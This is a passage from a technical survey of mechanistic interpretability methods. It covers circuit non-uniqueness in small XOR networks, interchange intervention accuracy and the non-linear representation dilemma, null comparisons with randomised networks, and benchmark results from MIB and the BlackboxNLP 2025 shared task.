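On the four real inputs, p and q hold Algorithm 2's intermediate values, while s and t hold Algorithm 1's. Any interchange intervention on p and q gives the output Algorithm 2 predicts, because r adds the same amount to s and t, which cancels out. Likewise, any interchange intervention on s and t gives the output Algorithm 1 predicts. Both algorithms therefore have an IIA of 100%.

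The two algorithms fail when combined into one that first works out Algorithm 2's values, then uses them and r to work out a OR b and a AND b. If the base is (1, 1) and p is replaced with its value from (1, 0), p and r are both 1. The combined algorithm then has a OR b and a AND b both equal to 1, and predicts 0. In the network, s is 2 and t is 1, so the output is 1, as Algorithm 2 alone predicts. No real input sets s to 2, so the combined algorithm fails only in a state that the network never normally reaches.

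### Trying every explanation

For the what-then-where search, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 candidate algorithms for XOR at a depth of three gates, then tried assigning each algorithm's intermediate values to different subsets of neurons. This is feasible only in a very small network. With six hidden neurons, for example, there are already 602 ways to assign two intermediate values to non-overlapping subsets, which together need not include every neuron.

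They tested each assignment, or mapping, with interchange interventions. With a separate source input for each of two intermediate values, the four possible inputs give just 64 combinations of base and sources. A mapping is perfect if its IIA is 100%, and minimal if no smaller mapping within it is also perfect. The minimality condition avoids counting the same match again with unneeded neurons added.

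In the example network, the search with two candidate algorithms found 159 perfect minimal mappings. The intervention test that the previous section used to choose candidates therefore left both the algorithm and its location ambiguous.

In their where-then-what search, Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on every input. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates that agreed with what the circuit's components computed. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

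The number may get so large partly because a single neuron can be read as several different logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activations on the four inputs are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. It is an OR gate if values above 0.2 count as 1, and an AND gate if only values above 0.6 do. If low values count as 1 instead, these become NOR and NAND. The choices for different neurons have to be compatible, but a few neurons with several options each can still produce many combinations.

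Some of these explanations barely differ. In a second network, four of the 56 formulas had perfect mappings, but two of the four used the same gates negated, in the same neurons, so they describe the same computation with 0 and 1 swapped. Counting each such pair once would give a fairer count of the different explanations, but it would not remove the ambiguity between algorithms like the two above, whose values are not negations of each other.

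### Larger networks and harder tasks

From the networks with the narrowest hidden layers to those with the widest, the median number of perfect minimal mappings grew from 8 to 3,700, and the number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping. Some of the growth is unavoidable because each extra neuron doubles the number of subsets to test, but the additional subsets could have failed.

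Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts but did not make explanations unique in general. Méloux and colleagues also report that the problem persisted when they changed the length of training or added noise. They then tried a less artificial task, training a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and again found more than one circuit. The circuit counts in these larger experiments are lower bounds.

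A follow-up study, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, varied the training of small networks on Boolean tasks. Wider layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Task complexity was a strong predictor of uniqueness, with simpler tasks leading to more redundant circuits.

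These results support the objection that XOR is too easy a test. XOR has only four input combinations, so a neuron that is either on or off has only 16 possible patterns across them and can easily match an intermediate value by coincidence. A task with six binary inputs has 64 input combinations and about 18 billion billion possible patterns, so a perfect match is much less likely to happen by chance.

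Testing more inputs helps rule out coincidental matches, but redundancy requires different tests. If a network has two complete routes to the same answer, each route will reproduce that answer on any number of inputs. In the hand-built network, for example, removing r and t leaves a circuit that still computes XOR correctly.

### Adding inputs outside the task

A series of forum posts repeated the XOR experiment and added criteria one at a time. The network in *How Far Can Observation Take Us?* had two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several of its circuits scored perfectly on the four standard inputs. Choosing the one with the fewest connections did not single out one circuit, because different circuits tied for the fewest.

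The post then compared the circuits with the full network on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the usual range, such as (0, 10). Neither test clearly separated the best two circuits. When the network had been trained almost without noise, the results differed more, but one circuit was more robust to noise while another did better outside the usual range.

Part of the difficulty is that training on XOR does not specify what the network should do with such inputs. If the full network behaves arbitrarily there, a circuit's failure to match that behaviour is weak evidence about how the network computes XOR.

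### Minimal circuits and richer interventions

Preferring smaller explanations can still leave more than one candidate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with a single binary input X. The network copies X into two internal values, A and B, and outputs A OR B. Keeping only A, only B, or both gives the right output. A preference for small circuits rules out keeping both, but it doesn't favour A or B, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

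Intervening on individual components distinguishes between the circuits. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B is unaffected and outputs 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A. This leaves the circuit containing both, which minimality rejected. As long as some explanation passes every test, adding tests can shorten the list of perfect explanations but never lengthen it.

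"Minimal" is also ambiguous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) separates four meanings of the term using another small XOR network. In a simplified version of its example, the output is the XOR of v₁, v₂ and v₃, where v₂ and v₃ vary but always equal each other. They cancel, so v₁ alone gives the right answer, but removing only v₂ or only v₃ makes some outputs wrong. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore keep all three, while a search that also tries pairs would keep only v₁.

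### Accounting for the parts left out

Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria, including stronger versions of causal abstraction, the theory behind IIA. A mapping with perfect IIA may cover only a few neurons. A stronger criterion would also require the mapping to account for what the remaining neurons do.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a later post in the same series, tested this idea on the small XOR network. It used one "clean" input and one "corrupted" input and exchanged activations between the two runs in four ways:

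| Property of the circuit | What the test swaps | Result if the circuit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run | The clean answer returns |
| Necessity | The circuit's corrupted activations into the clean run | The clean answer disappears |
| Completeness | The other neurons' clean activations into the corrupted run | The clean answer does not return |
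| Independence | The other neurons' corrupted activations into the clean run | The clean answer remains |

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. A single set of neurons had the highest score for both completeness and independence, the two tests that intervene on the parts outside the circuit. Sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with corrupted surroundings, but their results can differ because neurons that a test does not intervene on still respond to changes in earlier layers.

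This is the most promising result on reducing the count, though it comes from one toy network. It also identified only which neurons belonged to the circuit, because different choices of connections between those neurons all received the same scores.

### Alternative circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but several studies from 2026 found more than one for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a task can have several accurate circuits with little overlap. As a network grows, the number of possible circuits increases so fast that some very different ones produce almost the same output. If the model's top answer scores far enough above the alternatives, the small differences between these circuits do not change the answer. The paper also reports a circuit of three connections, none of which was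 indispensable by itself.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This seems to conflict with the argument about margins, which suggests that a confident answer should tolerate more variation in the circuit. The two papers may measure different things. If a set of neurons counts as a circuit because editing it changes the answer, an uncertain answer should be easier to change, so more sets would qualify.

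Whether the alternatives matter depends on whether they do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and found circuits that could not be interchanged. A researcher who finds two circuits therefore has to test whether one can replace the other before treating them as versions of a single explanation.

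### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation, but they consider non-uniqueness a problem if the aim is understanding. A unique explanation does seem unnecessary for many purposes. For example, someone who only wants to predict the output of the network with two copies of X can use either copy.

Control requires a more complete explanation. Suppose an engineer wants to stop that network from ever outputting 1 and knows only about the circuit that contains A. Removing A doesn't change the output, because B still carries the signal. The explanation is accurate, and the engineer could use it to force an output of 1 by setting A to 1, but it isn't enough to prevent that output. An engineer who knew that either circuit was sufficient on its own would remove both.

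*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers often find a circuit and then call it *the* circuit, which claims more than their evidence shows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well instead of picking one. For the XOR network, that could mean grouping negated copies together and stating which algorithms and locations remain. Listing every explanation is not feasible in a large model, but a researcher can still look for a second circuit that shares no components with the first.

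## Untrained language models that match an algorithm perfectly

The XOR networks matched several algorithms, but all of those algorithms solved XOR, and the search looked only at sets of neurons. A search that can also transform a layer's activations with an alignment map has far more ways to find a match. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the alignment map, almost any network that performs a task can match any algorithm for it. The paper also reports matching untrained language models to an algorithm with an IIA of 100%.

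### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem concerns a network and an algorithm for the same task. If they meet five conditions, each layer has an invertible map under which every interchange intervention gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The conditions are:

- **Someone could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on.** This is true of texts and of digital images. It is not strictly true of the equality network from two sections ago, whose inputs can be any real numbers in a range.
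- **Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.** Otherwise the layer would have lost information that the map needs. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised transformer meets this condition with probability 1, ignoring rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through an equality network and found no two with the same activations.
- **Every answer is reachable from every layer.** For each answer, some activation must make the rest of the network prefer it outright, even if no real input produces that activation. Some language models may have tokens that they can never rank first, but this seems to be rare.
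- **The network is large enough.** It needs a neuron for each causal variable, in layers that follow the algorithm's order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- **The network solves the task.** An invertible map leaves the activations as they were when nothing is swapped, so it cannot correct the network's ordinary answers.

None of these conditions concerns how the network solves the task.

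### Why a perfect map always exists

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. A simplified version for one layer uses the same base, (A, A, B, C), and source, (D, E, F, F), as before. The first coordinate of the new description stands for V₁, which is whether the first two items match.

The map describes every input with coordinates that each identify the input on their own. If the base is input 1 and the source is input 2, the base becomes (1, 1) and the source becomes (2, 2). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (2, 1).

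No real input has this description, because its coordinates disagree. The map can therefore translate it back into any activation not already assigned to another description. The description also identifies the base and source inputs, which determine the algorithm's prediction. Here the prediction is "true", so the map translates (2, 1) into an activation that makes the rest of the network output "true".

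The same method works for every other swap. There are always unused activations for the map to choose from, because small changes to an activation that produces "true" still produce "true". These activations form a continuous range, while the possible swaps are countable.

The resulting map is essentially a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Matching the same network to a different algorithm would only require changing the answers in the table.

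### Three maps on the equality task

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the equality experiments with three kinds of map:

- The identity map leaves the neurons as they are. The search adds neurons to each variable's set one at a time, choosing those that most improve the match.
- The linear map multiplies the activation by an orthogonal matrix, as in distributed alignment search (DAS).
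- The non-linear map is a reversible network, or RevNet. Each step splits the activation into two halves and adds to one half an amount that a small neural network calculates from the other. If the halves are 3 and 2, and the small network gives 5 for an input of 2, the result is 8 and 2. Calculating 5 from the 2 again and subtracting it reverses the step.

The trained networks had three layers of 16 neurons and were over 99% accurate. The identity map generally gave the lowest IIA. With the linear map, the IIA for V₁ alone and the IIA for V₁ and V₂ together fell substantially in the third layer, much as in the original DAS study. With a ten-layer RevNet, both were nearly perfect in all three layers.

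The RevNet result makes it less clear whether the drop in the third layer is evidence of where the network merges the two comparisons. The third layer may still encode both comparisons non-linearly, or the RevNet may be reconstructing them from whatever differences between inputs remain.

Sutter and colleagues then applied the maps to the first layer of networks with random weights. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, on swaps held out from its training. As the networks learned the task, simpler maps reached a similar IIA.

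However, when the causal variable was the identity of the first item, the IIA stayed around 50% with all three maps, even though the theorem suggests that a suitable map should exist. The RevNet apparently lacked the capacity to learn it. When trained on 1.28 million swaps, it fit at most 55% of them, but when trained on only 1,000, it could fit more than 99%.

The network's training seems to have made this map hard to learn. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same values of V₁ and V₂ were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest inputs with different values were about 0.015 apart, or 45 times as far. Among the raw inputs, the ratio was only about two. The layer still distinguished individual items, but only by tiny differences. A flexible map with limited capacity can therefore fit some hypotheses better than others, although a larger map might remove that difference.

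### Language models that cannot do the task

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models and indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John from earlier sections. One prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right answer is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second, and it outputs the other name.

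Sutter and colleagues searched the middle layer of models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. An eight-layer RevNet gave perfect IIA for the untrained versions of all four. The trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models also matched the algorithm, but less well than their untrained versions. Sutter and colleagues suggest that activations in small models may become too similar to each other late in training, which would make the names harder for the map to recover.

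The untrained models don't solve the task, so they fail the theorem's last condition. They can still have a perfect IIA because IIA measures only outputs after a swap. Suppose an untrained model answers "Kristi" to the prompt above, and the source prompt also repeats the second name. The variable has the same value in both prompts, so the algorithm still predicts "Juana" after the swap. The map can translate the mixture of the two activations into one that produces "Juana", which corrects the model's original answer.

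This suggests comparing the IIA with the network's ordinary accuracy. An IIA far above the accuracy is a sign that the map is producing the answers. A smaller excess is harder to interpret, and Sutter and colleagues sometimes found one with linear maps too.

They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA during training |
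|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model, rising roughly in line with its accuracy |

The dip may have occurred because the model was then predicting common words and largely ignoring the context, including the names. Unlike the linear map, the eight-layer map gives no sign of when the model learned the task.

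### When the map does the computation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that clearly shows how a map can perform part of an algorithm's computation. The circuit solves the equality task with two intermediate values. The first is whether the first pair matches, and the second is already the final answer, which the output copies.

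A map can re-describe these values as V₁ and V₂. V₁ is the circuit's first value, and V₂ is true when the circuit's two values are equal. The table follows the usual swap:

| | Circuit's values (first pair matches, final answer) | Re-described values (V₁, V₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | True, false | True, false |
| Source (D, E, F, F) | False, false | False, true |
| Base with V₁ from the source | False, true | False, false |

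After the swap, V₁ and V₂ are both false. Translating them back makes the final answer "true", as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, so the IIA is 100%. But it is the map that compares V₁ with V₂, when it translates the description back. The circuit does not compare them after this point, because its output only copies a value.

No rotation of the two values could do this. Changing V₁ from true to false must change the final answer from true to false when the second pair matches, and from false to true when it doesn't. After a rotation, the swap would push the answer in the same direction in both cases.

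Allowing only linear maps therefore prevents this false match, but it also excludes any variable that a network encodes non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position. They know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, but most searches have used linear methods, so this is weak evidence that there are none.

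Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map may miss a variable that the network represents, but a more flexible map may do the computation itself, and no principle determines how much flexibility is right. The dilemma also makes benchmark gains from non-linear methods hard to interpret, since they could come from finding a variable that linear maps miss or from using a more capable map.

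### Limiting the map and changing the inputs

One response is to measure how complex the map has to be. Before training, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model needed a RevNet with more than two layers for a good match. After enough training, one layer was sufficient, and a linear map came close. This reduction is evidence that training changed the model in a way that suits the algorithm, even though the trained and untrained models both score perfectly with the most flexible map.

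This resembles the earlier debate about how to account for a probe's own capacity, in which control tasks were one of several approaches. Sutter and colleagues note that nobody settled that debate. They lean towards treating the linear map's close fit to the model's accuracy as support for linear encoding, but admit they cannot justify this formally. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear encoding, and otherwise examining the trade-off between the map's complexity and its accuracy.

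Another response is to test the map on different kinds of input. A lookup table has no entries for new inputs, and the theorem does not guarantee that a map generalises. The learned maps did generalise to new swaps of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test set did not rule them out. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and a completely different set for testing, the IIA was low.

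Changing the names is a good test because the hypothesised algorithm does not depend on them. The price-comparison study used similar tests, and its false match in an untrained model disappeared on new prompts. But failing the test does not prove that the variable is absent, since a flexible map can overfit even when the model contains it. A researcher could check for overfitting by training a simpler map on the same names.

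### A philosophical answer to triviality

Philosophers debated a similar problem long before these experiments. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to a program's states is acceptable, the claim that an object implements a program becomes trivial. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the program's parts, including in situations that do not occur.

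Geiger and colleagues regard the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because a perfect IIA already concerns causal relations of this kind. They still accept its conclusion. They hold that a network implements an algorithm relative to a chosen class of maps, and that if the class includes every map, a network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task. Such a match can still be used to control the network, because it specifies which change to the activations will produce each effect the algorithm predicts.

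They deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. We usually explain a behaviour to predict what will happen with new inputs or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. A mapping that covers only the shapes and faces already tested doesn't support that prediction.

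This is a reasonable way to separate useful matches from useless ones, and it gives a philosophical justification for testing a map on new names. It also means that the choice of map depends partly on evidence. Geiger and colleagues cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of its task. They expect a match to generalise when its variables are native to how the system works, which might favour linear maps for some networks and non-linear ones for others.

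However, they may overstate how hard trivial matches are to find. They report that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn the necessary interventions. This holds for the hypothesis about the first item's identity, but reversible networks did learn perfect matches for untrained Pythia models.

Their answer also means that a high IIA establishes less by itself. If implementation is this easy, saying that a network implements an algorithm is not very informative unless the researcher also states which maps were allowed and what the match predicts.

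### Running a null comparison

A null comparison would have exposed the perfect scores of the eight-layer map, because the same search succeeds on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher runs the full search on the trained network and on B randomised networks, then counts the number k of randomised networks that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is:

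p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

Twenty randomised networks are enough for p to fall below 0.05, but only if the trained network scores higher than all of them. If one of them matches or exceeds its score, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. If all 20 reach an IIA of 100%, as the untrained Pythia models did, p is 1 even if the trained model also scores 100%.

The paper demonstrates the test on linear probes, with 100 randomised networks for each target:

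| Target | Model | Where the trained model beat the randomised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | In no layer, although every layer beat guessing |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia 160M | In the final layers |

The result for places shows why guessing is too easy a baseline. A probe on the model's input embeddings had an R² of about 0.45, and a probe on the last layer still had an R² of about 0.38 when the transformer blocks were randomised. Most of what a probe finds in the trained model may therefore come from the embeddings, and only the improvement over the randomised blocks is evidence of what the trained blocks add.

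Despite the sentiment result, BERT may have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the randomised networks grew in later layers, and a test can fail to detect a real difference.

The right null comparison depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether the architecture alone could produce the score. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the blocks, as in the test on places, shows whether the information was already in the embeddings. Randomising a single block tests that block's contribution, and a partly trained network helps show when the match appeared during training. A random rotation of the activations is a useful control for a search over single neurons, but not for DAS, which can learn to reverse the rotation.

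The comparison is fair only if the randomised and trained networks are searched with maps of the same size, the same amount of training data and the same number of attempts. Sutter and colleagues, for example, report the best of five or ten runs in several charts. Comparing the best of ten runs on a trained network with a single run on an untrained one would favour the trained network even if the two were equally easy to match.

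### Correcting for the number of candidates

The dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs because the analysis tested many small regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests. Searching through a neural network has the same problem. If none of the 93 activations in Gao and colleagues' small transformer matched a target, a threshold of p < 0.05 would still produce between four and five apparent matches on average.

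The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 93 candidates, the threshold becomes about 0.0005. Reaching it takes a lot of computation, because the smallest possible p-value with B randomised networks is 1/(B + 1), so at least 1,859 networks would be needed. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false matches among those reported, which suits a search where many matches are expected.

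Applying the formula to the search as a whole often takes less computation. The researcher searches all 93 activations in each randomised network, records only the best score, and compares the trained network's best score with those. The search has the same 93 chances to find a lucky match in each randomised network, so the p-value needs no further correction, and 19 randomised networks are enough to reach 0.05. If some candidates match by chance much more easily than others, the researcher should first put their scores on a common scale.

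The candidates include everything the researcher tried, not just the locations. Someone who tests four algorithms in ten layers with three map sizes has run 120 searches. Reporting only the best result is misleading unless the randomised networks also went through all 120.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that studies usually report IIA as a single number, without its uncertainty. With 10,000 independent swaps, an IIA of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. That margin covers only the choice of swaps, and training the map again from a different starting point may change the score by much more. Researchers should therefore report the results of all runs alongside the best one.

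Even when the p-value is low, other algorithms may fit equally well, as several did in the XOR networks. So the researcher also needs to run the same search with rival algorithms and report their scores.

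## Comparing search methods on shared language-model tasks

The searches described so far used different networks, hypotheses and test inputs, so their scores can't show which method works best. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on the same tasks and models. In its causal-variable track, MIB supplies a hypothesised algorithm, and researchers use each method to look for one of the algorithm's variables in a language model.

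According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), each submission must specify a location, such as a token position in one layer, an alignment map for the activation there, the map's inverse, and the coordinates of the map's output that are supposed to hold the variable. MIB then performs interchange interventions on held-out inputs and reports the IIA.

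### Moving the position of an answer

One task is a multiple-choice question whose prompt contains the answer. In an example from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), the base prompt contains the statement that coconuts are brown and a question about what colour they are. The four colours to choose from have the labels X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the right answer is C. In the source prompt, the labels are K, B, Q and D, and the right answer is the fourth, D.

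The hypothesised algorithm finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. MIB treats the position and the letter as separate variables, and they predict different results:

| What the swap moves from source to base | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | C |
| The position (fourth) | A |
| The letter (D) | D |

A search for the position succeeds on this pair only if the model answers A, which is not the original answer to either prompt. If both prompts had used the labels X, C, P and A, moving either the position or the letter should have produced A, so the test could not have distinguished the two.

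### Tasks, models and variables

MIB looks for the same two variables in ARC (Easy), school science questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. In two-digit addition, the variable is whether the ones column produces a carry. The sum 13 + 25 has no carry, so inserting one should change the answer from 38 to 48. MIB also includes the sentences about Mary and John, which it scores by a squared distance between logits instead of IIA.

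The models in MIB are GPT-2 Small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. MIB tests a model on a task only if the model is at least 75% accurate on it, because an algorithm that gives the right answers would poorly describe a less accurate model.

The remaining task comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing the others. Its dataset covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities, and MIB uses the country, continent and language of cities. Suppose a method has identified part of a model as storing a city's continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is a sentence about Tokyo. Swapping in the source's continent should change the answer from Europe to Asia. With the base prompt "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as French.

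Huang and colleagues score the two requirements separately and average them:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and Iso is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. A method that does nothing scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso, while one that replaces everything about Paris with everything about Tokyo scores 1 on Cause and 0 on Iso. Both methods average 0.5, so an average near 0.5 is poor.

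A perfect score may be impossible for some attributes. A city's country determines its continent, so changing the country from France to Japan while keeping the continent as Europe requires the model to represent inconsistent facts. Huang and colleagues accept that a model may not represent two attributes separately, and they think evidence of this reveals something about how the model organises its knowledge.

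### Scores for five ways of searching

The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. Three other methods learn a mask that chooses which coordinates to swap, and differ only in whether those coordinates are neurons (here, the individual numbers in the activation), principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) or sparse autoencoder features. The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation.

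The table gives the published IIA for Llama 3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Whole activation | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, letter | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |
| Multiple choice, position | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
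| Science questions, position | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| Addition, carry | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |
| City, continent | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| City, country | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
| City, language | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |

DAS has the highest average of the five methods for 17 of the 18 combinations of model and variable that MIB scores by IIA. The exception is the carry in Gemma, where DAS averages 31% and the mask over neurons averages 33%. Muratore and Mathis found that swapping a random subspace the same size as the DAS one gives 26%, so none of the five methods had much success locating a carry in Gemma. Gemma may add without a separate carry, or it may encode the carry in a way that these methods miss.

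Random subspaces score 33% for the position variable in every model, probably because a third of the test pairs require no change to the answer. If so, and if DAS passes every no-change test for the position in Llama, its average of 77% means it passes about 66% of the others. *PLOT* (2026) objects in general to mixing no-change pairs with the rest, because a method that has found nothing can score perfectly on pairs where the variable stays the same. It therefore tests each variable on two separate sets, one of pairs that should change the variable and one of pairs that should not, although most of the accuracies it reports are averages over both.

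If a model holds a variable in only a few layers, a method that finds it there and correctly finds nothing elsewhere will also have a low average over layers. The score at the best layer avoids this problem, but it can make a crude method look precise. For example, swapping the whole activation moves the answer letter perfectly at the best layer, because one late activation contains everything needed to produce the answer.

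### Why autoencoder features did no better than neurons

In all 16 combinations with results for both, the mask over sparse autoencoder features has a lower average IIA than the mask over neurons, even though sparse autoencoders are supposed to yield better candidates by separating concepts that individual neurons mix together. At the best layer, features score higher in only three combinations, by one percentage point each.

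One likely reason is that an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations with few active features, which does not require a feature for the variable being tested. A position in a list of four options could easily be spread across many features. Another likely reason is that the reconstruction is imperfect. Huang and colleagues note that an autoencoder is invertible only if its reconstruction error is zero. Whatever it fails to reconstruct is either lost or stays outside the features that the mask can swap. Neurons and rotated coordinates don't have this problem, since a full set of either contains the whole activation.

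The result is not evidence that single neurons represent these variables, because a mask can include many neurons, in which case it swaps much of the activation. MIB also doesn't test whether autoencoder features help discover concepts nobody has proposed, so the result doesn't show that they are useless for that purpose.

DAS has an advantage over all three masks because it can choose any direction, while a mask must choose from a fixed set. Like DAS, all three masks learn from the results of interventions, even when the coordinates they choose from were learned without supervision, so the usual description of the comparison as supervised against unsupervised methods is slightly misleading.

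### Training on the quantity being scored

DAS is trained to make swaps produce the predicted answers, and IIA measures whether they do. Testing on held-out inputs prevents DAS from scoring well by memorising the training pairs, but DAS could still score well by finding a direction that is unusually effective at pushing the model towards an answer. The earlier arguments about dormant pathways concern whether the model necessarily uses such a direction.

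In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare swapping each learned direction with swapping the whole activation at the same location. Swapping the whole activation involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. In one example, Qwen 2.5 0.5B reads a film review, and the swap should move its answer from "great" to "terrible". Just before the output, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the review. Swapping a single direction learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) there moves the log odds about three times as far.

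One part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole activation when the other parts have the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction has three times the total effect, the rest must have about minus two times the total effect. The usual DAS training rewards larger effects, so it tends to select directions whose effect the rest of the activation normally counteracts.

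To check that the training objective was responsible, they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole swap instead of making the source's answer as likely as possible. This removed most of the excess but also lowered accuracy. Just before the output, the median accuracy per model was 96–100% with the usual objective, 86–94% with the new one and 93–97% for the whole activation. A benchmark based on accuracy would therefore rank the usual objective higher, even though its effects are further from those the network produces.

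DAS also had a larger effect than swapping the whole activation at earlier layers. In 4,300 of the 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region where swapping the whole activation had no clear effect, DAS produced a significantly larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the whole-activation effect beside any learned effect, and not treating an effect that appears only with the learned direction as evidence that the network uses the location.

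MIB's scores for the answer letter show a similar pattern. DAS averages 95% in Gemma and 86% in Qwen, while swapping the whole activation averages 61% and 35%. Success here means that the model gives the source's letter, so swapping part of an activation succeeds more often than swapping all of it. Some of the difference may be harmless, because a whole swap can also overwrite information from the base prompt that later layers need. The scores don't separate this effect from that of the training objective.

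For the other variables, swapping the whole activation does not give a suitable ceiling. The swap transfers the letter along with the position, and a city's language along with its continent, so it should fail many of the tests even if the variable is present.

CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, subtracts each method's score on a control task with arbitrary labels from its score on the real task, much as Hewitt and Liang did for probes. Before the subtraction, the median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-activation score is between 2.1 and 3.1, depending on model size. After it, the ratio is above 1 only for the two smallest of nine models. So a good part of DAS's lead on this benchmark probably comes from its ability to make almost any assigned answer more likely.

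### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Only one team entered the causal-variable track, with two extensions of DAS. The first, called non-linear, passes the activation through a small feed-forward network during training. The second, called orthogonal, omits that network and applies only tanh, which compresses every number to between −1 and 1. Arad and colleagues attribute the gains to low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

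These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in the same form as before:

| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City, country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City, language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Addition, carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | Not submitted |
| Multiple choice, position | 77 (91) | Not submitted | 81 (94) |
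| Multiple choice, letter | 94 (100) | Not submitted | 95 (100) |

The improvement was substantial on cities, at 8 to 12 points, but small on multiple choice, and there was none on the carry. The team submitted nothing for the science questions or the sentences about Mary and John. The two methods performed almost equally on cities, so the extra feed-forward network seems to have contributed little there.

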